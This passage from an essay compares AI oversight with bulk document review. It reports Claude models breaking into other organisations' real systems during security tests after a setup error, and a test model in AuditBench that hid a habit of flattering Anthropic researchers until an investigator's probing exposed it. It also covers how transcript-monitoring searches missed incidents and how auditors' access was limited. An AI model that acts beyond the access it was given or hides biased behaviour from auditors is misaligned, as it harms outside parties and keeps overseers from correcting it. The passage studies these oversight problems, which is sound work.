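The developer also partly controls what outside auditors may see and publish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. Days before the review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access much like an employee's. METR's next assessment drew on extensive private data, and METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic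 in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but it leaves the public to rely on METR's conclusions without seeing most of that evidence, much like a hospital whose lawyer has read the whole contract but may report only whether to sign.

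### Are documents too unlike AI behaviour?

A sceptic could take these differences as proof that we can learn nothing about AI from contracts and tax returns. The harm in a contract is already on the page, even if nobody has noticed it, whereas the harm an AI system might do depends on how it would act in situations that may never have come up, and reading can't reveal actions it hasn't taken.

The strongest argument for the comparison is that people already oversee AI systems largely by reading what they produce, such as code, plans and transcripts of their actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a review of this kind. Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. They had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic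 used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It found a fourth later, when it was gathering material to share with METR and came across transcripts the search had missed.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

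These problems are familiar from bulk document review. The first search failed because it left out some of the files, not because a reader misunderstood them. The second relied on a quick filter for one kind of warning sign, which works well when people can name what they are looking for. The fourth incident came to light because an outsider was going to see the files. But the models hadn't tried to hide anything from the people reading the transcripts, so the episode supports the comparison on volume and attention more than on concealment.

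As the sceptic says, a transcript can't show what a system would do elsewhere. A hospital has the same problem with a clause that matters only when a ventilator fails on a Saturday night, and its auditor can deal with it by working through that night in advance. One of the models in AuditBench gave nothing but praise to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary questioning rarely revealed this. An investigator did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, because the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then posed as people from different AI companies, compared the answers, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.
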